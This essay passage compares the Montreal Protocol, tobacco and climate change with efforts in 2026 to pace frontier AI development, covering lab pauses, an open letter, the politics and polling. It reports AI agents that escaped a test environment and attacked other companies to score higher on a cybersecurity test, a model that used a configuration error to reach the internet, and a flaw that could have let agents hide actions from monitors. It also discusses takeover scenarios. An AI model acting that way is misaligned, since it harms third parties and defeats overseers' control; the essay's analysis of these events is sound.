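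Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. They acted much faster than they have on climate change, and on weaker evidence than they now have for it, which is hard to explain if doubt is the main obstacle to action.

Cost explains it better. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares estimates of what the ozone treaty and the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty would mean for the United States. The US government expected cutting CFCs to cost about $21 billion and, even if no other country joined in, to bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancers over more than a century. One estimate put Kyoto's cost to the country at $325 billion and its benefits at $12 billion. These figures are very uncertain, and the climate estimate depends heavily on how economists value damage in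 the distant future and in other countries. But an American president who believed them would have banned CFCs with or without a treaty and rejected Kyoto, even if nobody had lied to him about either.

The treaty also left countries worse off if they stayed out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not signed, and from 1990 rich members paid poorer ones to switch away from CFCs. An agreement in the delegation game would also have to leave those who stayed out worse off.

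However, luck was only part of the reason substitutes existed. DuPont stopped looking for them when it expected no regulation and invested heavily once it expected some. A convincing public warning can therefore make it easier to act, because companies that expect a ban have a reason to invent alternatives. Free communication can thus reduce dependence, provided that it starts early enough.

Cheating was also easy to detect, because scientists could measure the gas in the air instead of trusting factories' records. In 2018, scientists at remote stations reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. No similar outside measurement would reveal what an AI company is training.

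### AI in 2026: warnings from the people who build it

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

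A week later, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at its launch (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company but expected the need to arise only "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

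In August, OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the July incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down now (Amodei, 2026). He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Since then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the July incident, agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm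 could take over the entire internet.

He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman promised to match it, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

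The leaders of these closely competing companies told one another in public that they wanted to slow down, which made their shared wish unusually clear common knowledge. But they had no way to hold one another to slowing down. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law exists to stop companies from agreeing to hold back, usually for good reason.

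### Why governments did not join in

President Donald Trump refused to support an AI slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and called the companies' concerns "a hoax". NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports that he argued on Truth Social that the government already had enough power over AI companies and that China would gain most from an American slowdown.

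Trump gave both reasons within days of each other, and it is hard to tell which matters more to him. Better evidence about AI could change his mind if he refuses because he thinks the danger is a hoax. But it may make no difference if he fears losing to China, in which case he would need a reliable way to check whether China was slowing down too.

China's government did not offer to slow down either. Its foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering" and called for open development. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times, a state-run newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The suspicion had some basis, since Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips out of China while asking it to cooperate.

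On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty, though regular audits could at least help each company see whether the others were keeping their promises.

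Nobody has documented a campaign like the tobacco industry's to hide the dangers of AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, dismissed the risks as overblown, and AI investors spent heavily on the midterm elections, but the companies that make the most advanced models were among the loudest in warning about them. The public instead has to judge warnings from people who may profit by giving them. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said that Amodei's plan looked like regulatory capture, and that companies worried about their own models could slow down without anyone's permission. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on the advice of the company in the lead.

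Most Americans believed the warnings anyway. In a September AP-NORC survey, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the president's main reason for refusing.

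Another survey, by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in October, found that 57 per cent of Americans thought AI was bad for society. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, and 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Most Republicans and most Democrats thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*.

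Americans had noticed the problem and most wanted a change, but they had not settled on a remedy. Amodei wants limits, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Others fear regulators more than the companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes AI start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who warned that large companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that nobody had a plan for controlling the officials in charge.

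People who tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast may also choose a candidate for other reasons. In the October survey, half of them said AI was good for them personally.

### How much the pauses changed

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its test environments, and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents had reached the live internet, but OpenAI reported finding no easy way for them to do so without its monitors detecting them.

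The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. Unlike the people in Christiano's sensor story, OpenAI could still fix such weaknesses once people knew about them.

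Anthropic slowed down without a new incident. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but described new voluntary steps. The company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

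Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would lose almost half its lead by waiting six weeks, unless its competitors waited too. He therefore wants a law that makes every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

Waiting periods could also reduce the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. In the worst case, if all work stopped during each wait and China never waited, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead, and six 60-day waits would use up a 12-month lead. The real loss would be smaller because companies could continue most of their work. But a law that bound only American companies would probably come under pressure to end after a few generations of models.

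Sceptics doubt that Anthropic gave up much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic itself decides when it is ready to continue. The company kept releasing products, including two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares started trading. According to Freedom Bunker, not a very reliable source, Google released four models in its new Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. On this evidence, open warnings have not ended the race. People know about the danger and most want a slower pace, but companies continue because their rivals do.

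But the warnings did have some effect. OpenAI stopped training within weeks of its July incident, whereas cigarette companies denied the danger of their product for decades. The July attack hit other companies, which made it harder to keep secret, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Publicity also exposes a company to lawsuits, which Sacks mentioned as a selfish motive for slowing down. This is also a reason why public records can protect people. OpenAI might have paused even if nobody outside had found out, since it had its own reasons to fear agents that broke out of its systems. So although the pauses came after public incidents, it is uncertain how much the publicity contributed to them.

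Competition also seems less absolute than in Critch's stories. On the day the delay became news, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent. Tech Trenches notes that part of the rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the shares that day, but investors did not obviously punish the company for waiting. Amodei argues that competition can reward caution. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. This works only if applicants and rivals can learn what each company really does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits want.

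A few months is also too short to decide between the two readings. Fourteen years passed between the first major studies of smoking and the Surgeon General's report, and 13 between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. The Congress elected in November has not yet had a chance to act. If it passes an enforceable law, the AI case will start to look like ozone. The case will look more like climate change if voters keep asking for such a law and rivalry with China keeps preventing it. But a response that took 13 years could come too late for AI, which may leave much less time than these other problems did.

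### What all four cases leave untested

In all these cases, the industries still needed people. Cigarette companies needed smokers and had to obey the courts. DuPont could not sell a banned gas, and oil companies still depend on workers, customers and permits. OpenAI's staff could stop its training runs, and the American president could probably have stopped all the leading companies. When governments failed to act, it was because of what voters, rivals or donors wanted, and they could still have enforced an order.

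Climate change is the case most like the later stages of Critch's stories, because a sudden end to fossil fuels would cause famine and blackouts. But people run the power stations and can build other kinds, so they can reduce their dependence on fossil fuels. None of the industries in these four cases could supply, defend and repair itself without human help, and none tried to stop people who had the law, the money and the army on their side. The cases are therefore evidence about how people behave while they can still correct course, but not about what an informed public could do about a production web that no longer depended on people.
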